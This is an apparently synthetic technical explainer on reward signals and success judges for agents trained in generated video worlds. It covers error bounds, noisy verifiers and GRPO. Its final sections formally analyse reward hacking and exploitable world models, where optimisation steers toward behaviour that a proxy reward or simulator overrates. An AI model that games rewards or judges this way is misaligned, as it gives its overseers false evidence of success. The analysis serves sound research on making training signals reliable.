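# Rewards and success detection for agents trained in generated worlds

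## What a generated world supplies and what it leaves out

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and actions. Many recent ones produce video. The agent, which may be a program steering a game character or a controller moving a robot arm, picks an action, the model generates the next few frames, and the agent uses them to pick its next action. A generated world is an environment whose observations come from a world model rather than a game engine, a physics simulator or a camera. Generated worlds are appealing mostly because training in them takes fewer resources than training on a physical robot, which requires a great many trials and someone to reset the scene between them. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, also cite the need for human supervision and the safety risks of physical training.

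Besides images, an agent learning by trial and error needs a score for what it did and a signal that the attempt is over. Most generated worlds provide neither, so developers have to add them using a learned predictor, a second model that scores the video, a programmed rule or human labels. Any of these methods can make errors, and the video being scored can also be wrong.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

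Reinforcement learning makes an agent's well-rewarded behaviour more likely. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and chooses an action $a_t$ using its policy $\pi$, the rule or network that turns observations into actions. The state $s_t$ is the complete situation, including things the image leaves out, such as what is behind the plate or how heavy the carrot is. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$, given $s_t$ and $a_t$. The reward $r_t$ is the number that the agent is trained to increase. A rollout is one sequence of actions and observations produced by running a policy in an environment. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to end.

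*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) defines the reward for robots that follow instructions. Both the policy and the reward function $R(s_t, g)$ take a goal $g$ in plain language, such as "put the carrot on the plate". An episode lasts $H$ steps. The reward is 0 until the last step, when it is 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is its expected reward, $\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(s_H, g)]$, which is therefore its success rate.

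Where rewards can arrive at any step and episodes vary in length, two more quantities matter. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size. The continuation signal $c_t$ is 1 while the episode goes on and 0 once it has ended. The value of a state under a policy is then

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, c_t\, V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) \,\right].$$

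The continuation signal affects the return that training maximises, even when every reward is correct. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step in which the carrot lies on the plate, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the episode ends at the first such step, the return from that step is 1. If the episode never ends and the carrot stays on the plate, the return is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. Discounting also favours speed, because a single reward of 1 is worth about 0.82 from 20 steps away and about 0.55 from 60.

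### A state that code can read

A game engine or physics simulator stores its state as named variables, such as object positions, velocities, contacts between surfaces, or the contents of an inventory, and draws the image from them. A programmer can define a reward with a few lines of code that read those variables and, for example, return 1 if the carrot's centre is within three centimetres of the plate's and the gripper is open. The same code can end the episode. Quevedo and colleagues count the lack of a reward function among the major bottlenecks for using video generation as a simulator, whereas ordinary simulation software can compute a reward from the relative locations of objects.

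A video world model has no such variables. It keeps information about the scene in earlier frames and in neural network activations, and none of those numbers is labeled "carrot". In an interview for Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Genie co-lead Shlomi Fruchter describes scenes that the model simulates end to end, "with no game engine running in the background".

Some learned world models do keep a form of state. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) distinguish video models from state-based models, which compress each observation into a compact internal ("latent") state, predict the next latent state from the action, and commonly predict a reward from it too. But a latent state is a list of unlabelled numbers, so a programmer cannot look up the carrot in it without first training something to find it. Mei and colleagues also describe video models that build on an explicit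 three-dimensional representation of the scene, such as a point cloud. A programmer can inspect the geometry in these models, but geometry alone does not identify which points belong to the carrot.

### Two generated worlds and their outputs

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns a text prompt into a scene a user can move through in real time for a few minutes, at 24 frames per second and 720p. The model generates each frame in turn from the description and the user's actions. It outputs images, and the announcement does not mention a reward or an end-of-episode signal. To test whether such worlds would suit agent training, the team connected SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual settings, and gave it goals to pursue. Genie 3 received SIMA's navigation actions but not its goals, and generated what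 followed from those actions.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter correctly point out that other environments don't contain the agent's goal either. But a programmer can add a task to a physics engine by reading its variables, whereas Genie 3 provides only pixels. This matters most for things out of view. If the goal is to leave a key in a drawer and come back later, a physics engine still stores the key's position, while Genie 3 relies on a visual memory that reaches back about a minute. Genie 3's limit of a few minutes per session can't serve as an end signal, because the session stops whether or not the agent has finished.

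The successor described in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* adds sound to the video but still supplies no reward. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, Google released it as a research preview on 27 October 2026, and its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Another addition is a second model that runs alongside it. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that this model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, follows the running scene, splits a task into steps and checks whether each step is complete. It therefore judges success, but to steer the simulation rather than to reward an agent. In a robotics example from Google DeepMind, another Gemini model writes a plan and passes its steps to Genie 4 as text captions during rendering, so here the task does enter the generator. Footage of a robot completing a step might then result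 more from the caption than from the robot's actions, which would make it weak evidence that the actions work.

The robot case comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, who train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions, inside an adapted version of the video generator Wan2.2. At each call the video model takes five frames of 256 by 256 pixels, one fixed reference frame and the four most recent, together with the actions that belong to them and a block of eight proposed actions. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, an action is seven numbers: three for translation, three for rotation, one for the gripper. The model returns eight new colour frames. The last four become context for the next call, and so the rollout continues. With a hat marking anything that a learned model supplies, one call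 is

$$\hat{o}_{t+1:t+8} \sim \hat{T}(\,\cdot \mid \text{recent frames},\, a_{t:t+7}).$$

The instruction goes to the policy, not the video model. Chen and colleagues state that the video model predicts visual transitions, not rewards. A separate network scores the generated frames for task completion.

### Four sources for the missing signal

One option is to train a reward predictor together with the world model. Liu and colleagues attach a small network, a reward head, to the internal representation $z_t$ from which their video model decodes its frames. The head outputs $\hat{r}_t = \phi(z_t)$, and its squared error, weighted by $\lambda$, is added to the video loss as $\lambda \sum_t (\hat{r}_t - r_t)^2$. During policy training, they convert the output to success or failure with a threshold. Training the head requires rollouts labeled with true rewards, including failures, so they collected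 about 35,000 simulated rollouts over 23 tasks, plus roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. They argue that joint training ties the reward to the generated outcome and also improves the video, because the generator has to represent the difference between a grasp and a near miss. However, an error in $z_t$ can affect both the frames and the reward.

A judge is a model that scores a rollout against a stated goal. A judge that outputs only success or failure is a success detector. The judge is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text. Quevedo and colleagues, whose system was later named WorldGym, sample frames from the generated video, send them with the task description to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ask whether the robot completed the task. The VLM needs no training for the particular task, which is its main attraction.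 Mei and colleagues caution that VLMs hallucinate too and can feed misleading rewards into training. They also list methods that use no language model, such as scoring footage by the probability a video prediction model assigns to it.

With a programmed check, a person writes the success condition as code. In a physics simulator, the code reads the variables directly. In a generated world, it needs a state readout, meaning explicit quantities such as positions or contacts that another model decodes from the frames or from the world model's activations. Parts of such a readout already exist. Quevedo and colleagues use segmentation and tracking software to pick out the robot arm in generated frames, though they do this to compare the frames with real recordings, not to compute a reward.

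Finally, people can watch rollouts and label them. They already do this on hardware. Mei and colleagues point out that for each trial, someone must reset the scene, observe the robot and record a score, which can be pass/fail or give partial credit. Reinforcement learning uses far more rollouts than anyone could watch, so human labels are more often used to train a reward model (a model that outputs reward or progress from observations) or to audit a judge than to reward the policy directly.

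### A carrot that moves by itself

Suppose the goal is "put the carrot on the plate". The gripper comes down two centimetres to the left of the carrot, closes on nothing, rises, moves to the plate and opens. With a real robot, the carrot would still be on the table. In the generated video, it jumps to the plate as the gripper opens and is lying there in the last frame.

The case is invented but plausible. Liu and colleagues found that current video models, including Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2, frequently show a successful outcome after actions that narrowly miss. They point out that robot datasets collected for imitation consist mostly of successful executions, so a generator trained on them has few examples of what follows a near miss. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange vanishing from one generated scene and one object turning into another.

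A jointly trained reward head would most likely predict success, because it uses the same representation the frames are generated from, and in that representation the carrot is now on the plate. It might still predict failure if its training included many labelled near misses, since $z_t$ may retain some information about the gripper's path.

A VLM judge that receives only the last frame, or a few frames, would also report success. The jump takes a fraction of a second and can fall between two sampled frames. A good judge that receives every frame and is asked whether the robot moved the carrot should answer no.

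In a physics simulator, the carrot would not have jumped to the plate, so a programmed check would return failure. In the generated world, the check depends on a readout, which would correctly locate the carrot on the plate and lead the check to return success. A stricter check that also required the carrot to be between the fingers while it moves would return failure.

A human labeller who answers yes to "Is the carrot on the plate?" answers no when asked whether the robot put it there.

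So all four can report success without any of them malfunctioning. The answer depends on whether the question is only about the carrot's final position or also about how the carrot got there.

### Simulator error and judge error

The carrot's jump is a simulator error, meaning that the generated world shows something the same actions would not cause in the real environment. A judge error is a verdict that contradicts what the footage shows about the question asked. Either error can produce a false success, where a rollout is rewarded as a success although the behaviour would fail in the real environment. The two errors can also occur together and cancel out.

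| Same actions in reality | Generated footage | Verdict | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot stays on the table | Carrot ends on the plate | Success | Simulator error, giving a false success |
| Carrot stays on the table | Carrot stays on the table | Success | Judge error, giving a false success |
| Carrot stays on the table | Carrot ends on the plate | Failure, because the judge overlooks the carrot | Both errors, and a correct reward by luck |
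| Carrot ends on the plate | Carrot slips and falls | Failure | Simulator error, so a good attempt earns nothing |

The same split applies to averages. Let $\hat{\rho}(\pi)$ be the success rate that a learned reward $\hat{R}$ reports for a policy in a generated world, and let $R^{*}$ be the verdict of a faultless judge on the same footage. Then

$$\hat{\rho}(\pi) - \rho(\pi) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(\hat{o}_{0:H}, g)] - \mathbb{E}[R^{*}(\hat{o}_{0:H}, g)]\Big) + \Big(\mathbb{E}[R^{*}(\hat{o}_{0:H}, g)] - \rho(\pi)\Big).$$

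The first bracket is the net effect of judge error, and the second is the net effect of simulator error. This only splits the total into two parts, and bounding the brackets requires assumptions about $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}$. But it shows that the total can be small even when both errors are large, if they have opposite signs.

The two errors also need different tests. A better judge, or a patient person, can find a judge error by reviewing the footage. Footage alone often cannot reveal a simulator error, because most are subtle. For example, the generated fingers may close on an object that the real ones would have missed by a centimetre, and the result looks like a good grasp. Detecting this requires comparing the footage with the real outcome of the same actions, or using a model trained on such comparisons. Image-quality scores can fail to detect these errors too. In Chen and colleagues'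 LIBERO test, people marked 18 of 50 generated clips as hallucinated, and a standard image-quality score did worse than chance at separating those clips from the rest.

Liu and colleagues come close to measuring the two errors separately. They replayed recorded actions through their video model, with 50 samples for each of eight tasks, six on LIBERO and two on a real robot. On average, the outcome visible in the final generated frames matched the true outcome in 88.5% of cases, and the reward head's outcome matched it in 87.25%. By the first figure, about one generated clip in nine showed a success as a failure or the reverse, even without counting errors by the reward head.

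The averages are close, but the reward head and the generated frames do not always fail on the same clips. When the real robot had to place a cup, the head was right in 94% of samples and the frames in 90%, so in at least two clips the head gave the true outcome while the frames showed the wrong one. When it had to push a cube, the head was right in 78% and the frames in 84%, so at least three clips had correct frames and a wrong reward. These agreement rates also count false and missed successes equally, although a policy in training receives reward for a false success and none for a missed one.

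## How much value error follows from a wrong simulator and a wrong reward

The gap between reported and real success can be split into judge error and simulator error, but this split does not show how large each part can become. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, addresses this. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. If the learned reward and the learned transitions are each wrong by at most a known amount at every step, the lemma bounds the difference between a fixed policy's value in the learned world and its value in the real one.

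### Deriving the simulation lemma

Let the real environment have transition function $T$ and reward $r(s,a)$, and let the generated world have $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{r}(s,a)$, with the same states, actions and discount factor. All rewards, true and learned, lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Suppose that for every state and action

$$|\hat{r}(s,a) - r(s,a)| \le e_r, \qquad \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat{T}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le e_p.$$

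The total variation distance (TV) is the share of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With $e_p = 0.01$, the simulator puts at most 1% of its probability on the wrong next states.

Write out the value equation for both worlds, leaving out the continuation signal, subtract, and add and subtract the true value averaged over the simulator's next states. For the actions that the policy chooses, this gives

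$$\hat{V}(s) - V(s) = \big(\hat{r} - r\big) + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{T}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{T}}\big[\hat{V}(s') - V(s')\big].$$

The reward difference is at most $e_r$. The middle part compares the same value function under two next-state distributions. They differ by at most $e_p$ of probability, and no two states differ in value by more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $\gamma e_p R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. What remains is the same gap one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap at any state, it is at most $\gamma\Delta$. So $\Delta \le e_r + \gamma e_p R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

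$$|\hat{V}(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{e_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_p\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Many papers write the transition term with an extra 2 in the denominator, including *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026). These papers measure transition error as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, so the bounds are identical.

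The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. A wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs, so the total error from wrong rewards grows linearly with the horizon. A wrong transition puts the agent in the wrong state, and every later reward may then be wrong too, so the error from wrong transitions grows with the square of the horizon. In an undiscounted episode of $H$ steps with $R_{\max}=1$, for example, the transition term is $e_p H(H-1)/2$, while the reward term is only $e_r H$.

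With $R_{\max} = 1$, a simulator with $e_r = 0.02$ and $e_p = 0.01$ would be excellent. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward term is 0.2 and the transition term is 0.9, so the value error is at most 1.1, against a largest possible value of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward term is 2 and the transition term is 99. Their sum, 101, exceeds the largest possible value of 100, so the lemma does not constrain the error.

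### The tight bound

Part of that 101 comes from double counting. At every step, the recursion counts another 1% of all the probability as misplaced, including probability it has already counted. After 100 steps the total reaches 100%, and it keeps growing. Lobel and Parr fix this by tracking how much the two state distributions still overlap.

The same argument works as a coupling, meaning that one runs the policy in both worlds from the same start and lets them share their random draws wherever possible. From a shared state, the two worlds can move to the same next state with probability at least $1-e_p$. They therefore still agree after $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-e_p)^k$. While they agree, their expected rewards differ by at most $e_r$. Once they have parted, the rewards can differ by as much as $R_{\max}$. Summing over all steps,

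$$|\hat{V} - V| \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Big[(1-e_p)^k e_r + \big(1-(1-e_p)^k\big)R_{\max}\Big] = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R_{\max}-e_r}{1-\gamma(1-e_p)}.$$

| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Simulation lemma | 1.1 | 101 |
| Tight bound | 1.01 | 50.8 |
| Part of the tight bound due to transitions | 0.83 | 49.7 |

The correction hardly changes the bound at the short horizon but halves it at the long one. The halved bound is informative but still very large. A simulator that is 99% right at each step ($e_p = 0.01$) can misstate a policy's value by half of the possible range, and the two worlds have only an even chance of still agreeing after 69 steps.

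Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In a carrot version of their case, the real carrot stays on the plate forever and earns 1 per step, while the simulated carrot has a 1% chance per step of falling off for good. With correct rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value is 100 and the simulated value is about 50. If the two worlds are swapped, the simulator overestimates the value by the same amount, which is a false success. The 1% acts exactly like an extra chance that the episode ends, so an error in a learned continuation signal can distort the value by a similar amount. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how one trains the simulator rather than from a sharper analysis.

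So far the policy has been fixed. Lobel and Parr show that if a developer instead picks the policy that is best in the generated world, it falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the value error. Twice 50.8 is more than 100, so even the tight bound is uninformative for policy selection at $\gamma = 0.99$. Errors of this size can also reverse the ranking of two policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a horizon within which such reversals stay small.

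These are worst cases, and the error can be much smaller in ordinary ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small engine-replacement example in which the planner knows the rewards but estimates transition probabilities from samples. With 25 samples for each state and action, the average value error was 0.50, while the simulation lemma's bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, the error was 0.036 and the bound was 1.02. The bound was about 28 times the actual error in both cases, and the planner found the correct policy in all 200 repetitions at every sample size. But only one transition in the example was uncertain, far fewer than in a video model.

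### States that only the simulator produces

The condition on $e_r$ covers every state because the last term of the derivation averages the value gap over next states drawn from $\hat{T}$. The reward must therefore be accurate on any state the simulator produces, including those the real environment never reaches. A developer who measures a reward model's average error as 0.02 on held-out camera frames cannot conclude that $e_r = 0.02$.

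The tight bound avoids the problem by assuming the worst once the two worlds diverge. The coupling argument uses $e_r$ only while they agree, when the states are real. Of the 50.8 at $\gamma = 0.99$, only about 1.0 comes from $e_r$, and the rest comes from counting the full reward as error at every step after the worlds diverge. Accuracy on real frames supports only this kind of worst-case guarantee, and it must hold on the frames that the policy in question visits, not just those in the dataset. Showing that a simulator error did less harm than the maximum requires knowing how the reward model scores generated frames.

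The correct score isn't always obvious. The carrot that jumps to the plate leaves an ordinary scene, for which the right reward is 1. But if an orange dissolves into a smear, the scene has no counterpart in the real world and the task definition doesn't cover it. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows the same problem in a small video game called Shooter, in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit earns 10 and a bullseye earns 20. The learned dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it, which doesn't include the bullet below the target, so the model draws a malformed explosion. A reward function that is correct on every screen of the real game could still assign any number to that one.

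Talvitie compared three reward models inside the same flawed simulator. The first was a hand-coded check for the real game's explosions, the kind that anyone who knows the rules would write. Planning with it failed because the simulator never drew an explosion that the check recognised, so hitting a target appeared to give no reward. The second was trained on real screens and did somewhat better, but still poorly. The third was trained on the simulator's own screens. Talvitie ran the same actions in the game and the simulator, and labelled each simulated screen with the reward the real game gave at that step. With this reward model, planning did about as well as with a perfect model, provided that the dynamics model had also been trained on its own rollouts.

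The theory behind this replaces both error terms by one. For $K$ steps, with $s_k$ the real state and $\hat{s}_k$ the simulated state after the same actions,

$$\text{average value error} \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{k-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, r(s_k, a_k) - \hat{r}(\hat{s}_k, a_k) \,\big|.$$

The bound has no separate transition term, so the simulated frames may be quite wrong as long as the rewards match. The proof requires a deterministic environment and actions chosen without looking at the current state. A robot policy that reacts to camera images violates the second requirement. Still, a laboratory can measure the bound's right-hand side. Liu and colleagues came close to doing so in a replay test, where the reward head missed the true outcome in 12.75% of samples. That figure applies to the recorded actions, and a policy in training will soon choose others.

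### Counting how far off a prediction is

If the real and generated next frames are both deterministic and differ by one shade in one pixel, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the maximum, because the distributions do not overlap. A value like $e_p = 0.01$ therefore makes sense only for a coarse description of the scene, such as whether the carrot is on the plate.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the error by distance instead, with learned reward and learned dynamics together. Their $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ the largest reward error. They assume deterministic dynamics and limits on how sensitive everything is: moving the state or action by a distance $d$ changes the next state by at most $L_f d$ and the reward by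 at most $L_r d$, and moving the state by $d$ changes the policy's action by at most $L_\pi d$. Then

$$|\hat{V} - V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The reward term is unchanged. The dynamics term is now proportional to the size of the prediction error, which is a clear improvement when the simulator is always slightly off. But the formula holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ must be below about 1.01, so small displacements can hardly grow from one step to the next. Grasping fits these assumptions poorly, because a centimetre's difference determines whether the fingers close on the carrot or beside it, and a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at success has no finite $L_r$.

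Timor and colleagues checked the inequality on 525 small artificial problems that largely respect the assumptions, and it held on all of them. The typical bound was 29 times the actual error on one family of problems and 286 times on the other, though in the worst problems the error came within 0.1% of the bound. They also measured how quickly each model improves with data, in a synthetic control task whose true dynamics and reward were random neural networks. Reward error fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of samples (exponent 0.96), and dynamics error fell far more slowly (exponent 0.11). By those fits, halving the reward error takes about twice the data, and halving the dynamics error takes roughly 500 times as much. These exponents can't be assumed to hold for robots, but a single number is plausibly easier to learn than a whole next state. They measured both errors on held-out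 true transitions, as a stand-in for the worst-case errors in their formula, so the reward curve doesn't show how accurate the learned reward is on states the simulator invents.

### One verdict per rollout

If the only reward is a success verdict at the end of the rollout, a wrong transition can spoil only that one reward, and the square of the horizon disappears. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove this form for software agents that choose among candidate programs by predicting how each would run. For a process of $H$ steps, simulator error at most $e_p$ per step and evaluator error at most $e_{\text{eval}}$, the predicted score is off by at most

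$$\min\{1,\, H e_p\} + e_{\text{eval}}.$$

With $e_p = 0.01$ and $e_{\text{eval}} = 0.02$, the bound is 0.22 for 20 steps. For 100 steps it is above 1, so it is useless. The coupling argument tightens the simulator's share from $He_p$ to $1-(1-e_p)^H$, which is 0.18 for 20 steps and 0.63 for 100. The evaluator's error is again a maximum over all end states, including invented ones.

For a judge that answers only success or failure, a single worst-case number hides a useful structure. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's rollouts in which the footage shows a success. Let $t$ be the judge's hit rate, the chance that it rewards a success, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that it rewards a failure. The mean reward is

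$$t\,p + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p,$$

and the share of rewards that go to actual successes is $tp/(f + (t-f)p)$. Take $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, chosen for illustration and not measured on any judge.

| Success rate $p$ | Mean reward | Share of rewards earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 27% |
| 0.125 | 0.175 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 98% |

The same judge gives mostly false rewards to a beginner policy and mostly earned ones to a competent policy. At a 5% success rate, there are 19 failures for each success. The judge rewards 10% of failures and 70% of successes, so it gives 1.9 false rewards for every 0.7 earned ones. Training usually starts at the low success rates near the top of this table.

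Yet the policy can still learn from such a judge. The mean reward is linear in $p$, so whenever $t > f$, a policy that succeeds more often also receives more reward. The gradient of the mean reward is $(t-f)$ times the gradient of $p$, so here it has the right direction but 60% of the length. This assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the outcome, not on the behaviour that led to it, so that every failure has the same chance $f$ of being rewarded.

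*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same linear relation for language models trained on automatically checked answers, and states the independence assumption explicitly. It also shows that, if both rates are known, replacing each verdict $v$ with $(v-f)/(t-f)$ removes the shrinkage and makes the average correct again. In the example, this turns a 1 into 1.5 and a 0 into about −0.17. But the correction adds no information, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, cancels any correction of this form because it rescales the rewards within each group of attempts to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

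GRPO also changes how much the judge's errors affect learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive that the average gap between the rescaled rewards of good and bad attempts is $(t-f)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. With the example's numbers, the gap at $p = 0.5$ is 1.2, which is 61% of the 2.0 a perfect judge would give. At $p = 0.05$ it is 1.8, which is 39% of a perfect judge's 4.6, so false alarms shrink the gap most when successes are rare. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code with artificially corrupted verdicts, accuracy rose when $t$ exceeded $f$ and fell when $f$ exceeded $t$. They predict that, as long as $t > f$ and the rates stay fixed, noise delays learning but does not lower final performance.

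*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs over a grid of error rates, some close to those in the example. With 30% of successes missed, the peak score was 0.900 at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.893 at 15%, no worse than the 0.892 reached when both error rates were 5%. Each score comes from a single run. When both error rates were 50%, the verdicts carried no information about correctness, but the peak score was still 0.781. Much of the score must therefore come from something other than the verdicts, probably what the model could do before training.

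In a generated world, $p$ is the success rate in the footage, and simulator error can shift it. By the coupling argument, an error of $e_p = 0.01$ per step can shift each policy's success rate by up to 0.18 over 20 steps. The judge in the example then shrinks any difference between two policies to 60% of its size. The theory therefore guarantees that the higher-scoring policy is really better only if the two mean rewards differ by more than $0.6 \times 2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.22$. During training, successive versions of a policy usually differ by much less.

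The independence assumption is the weaker part of the argument. A carrot that comes to rest beside the plate's rim probably fools a judge more often than one that never left the table, and $f$ would then depend on how the policy fails. Timor and colleagues show mathematically that random reward errors with zero mean leave the expected gradient correct and average out over more rollouts, while a systematic error that varies with behaviour adds its own gradient, which no number of rollouts removes. In the example with constant $t$ and $f$, that extra gradient is parallel to the true one and only shortens it, but in general it can point in any direction.

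Experiments with language models show both patterns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random errors in the verdicts slowed training but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the correct one, the false-alarm rate among the model's answers rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, and training stalled below the level it reached with correct verdicts. Another systematic pattern of false alarms drove the true reward to almost zero. In both cases the verifier's rules stayed fixed during training, while the model shifted toward wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

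## When optimisation turns errors into false success

A value bound such as the simulation lemma limits how far one policy's simulated value can be from its real value. Training, however, produces many policies and moves toward those that score best. A behaviour can score well because it works, or because the simulator or the judge overrates it. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies each succeed in 10% of real attempts, and the success rate measured in a generated world is correct for 990 of them and 80% for the other ten. The average error is 0.7 percentage points, but choosing the highest score selects one of the ten policies whose error is 70 points.

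Strictly, the lemma covers those ten too, but developers measure errors on recorded footage or recorded actions, before training has steered the agent towards the exceptions. An early case was an agent trained in 2018 in a learned version of the video game Doom.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the reward side of this problem its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy, the reward that training actually uses. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

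$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition doesn't assume that training ever finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues define optimisation as any search that produces a sequence of policies and tends toward higher proxy reward. Because they assume nothing else about the search's path, one such pair is enough to make the rewards hackable.

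Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a policy that earns more of this reward never does worse on the true reward. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also be safe or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a flat reward of 1 per room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the owner values the result less (2.5 against 3).

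For larger policy sets, the safe cases disappear. A policy's value is a linear function of its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently in a region with volume, a small step in some direction raises one and lowers the other, which gives a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set with volume, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also have volume.

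With finitely many policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later added a small missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result offers limited reassurance, because it doesn't establish whether a particular trained judge is such a proxy.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. A misordering of any size counts, and so does a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training would rarely find. A hackable proxy is therefore far from certain to be hacked. In a 2022 experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate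 with the true reward, and such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. For a robot, the reference could be its policy before training in the generated world, so a proxy would be hackable if maximising it left the robot worse than it started.

### Exploitable world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and changes the transitions. A true transition function $T$ and a learned one $\hat{T}$ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

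$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi).$$

The inequalities match the earlier ones, but the earlier proof doesn't carry over. Value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, because each transition determines where the next one starts. The 2026 paper instead shows that value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If two such functions always rise and fall together in one small region of policies, they rank all policies alike. So if policies rank differently in two worlds, some small change to a policy raises its value in one world and lowers it in the other.

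Exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets. A simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it reproduces the real ranking exactly or gives every policy the same value. This also holds for nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies.

One can rewrite every case of exploitation as a case of reward hacking. Given a misordered pair, one can keep the real environment and define a new reward for whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$. The new reward ranks $\pi'$ first while the true reward ranks $\pi$ first, so the two rewards are hackable. But the new reward depends on the misordered pair, so one must already know the exploit to define it. The result therefore doesn't turn a defence against reward hacking into a defence against exploitation.

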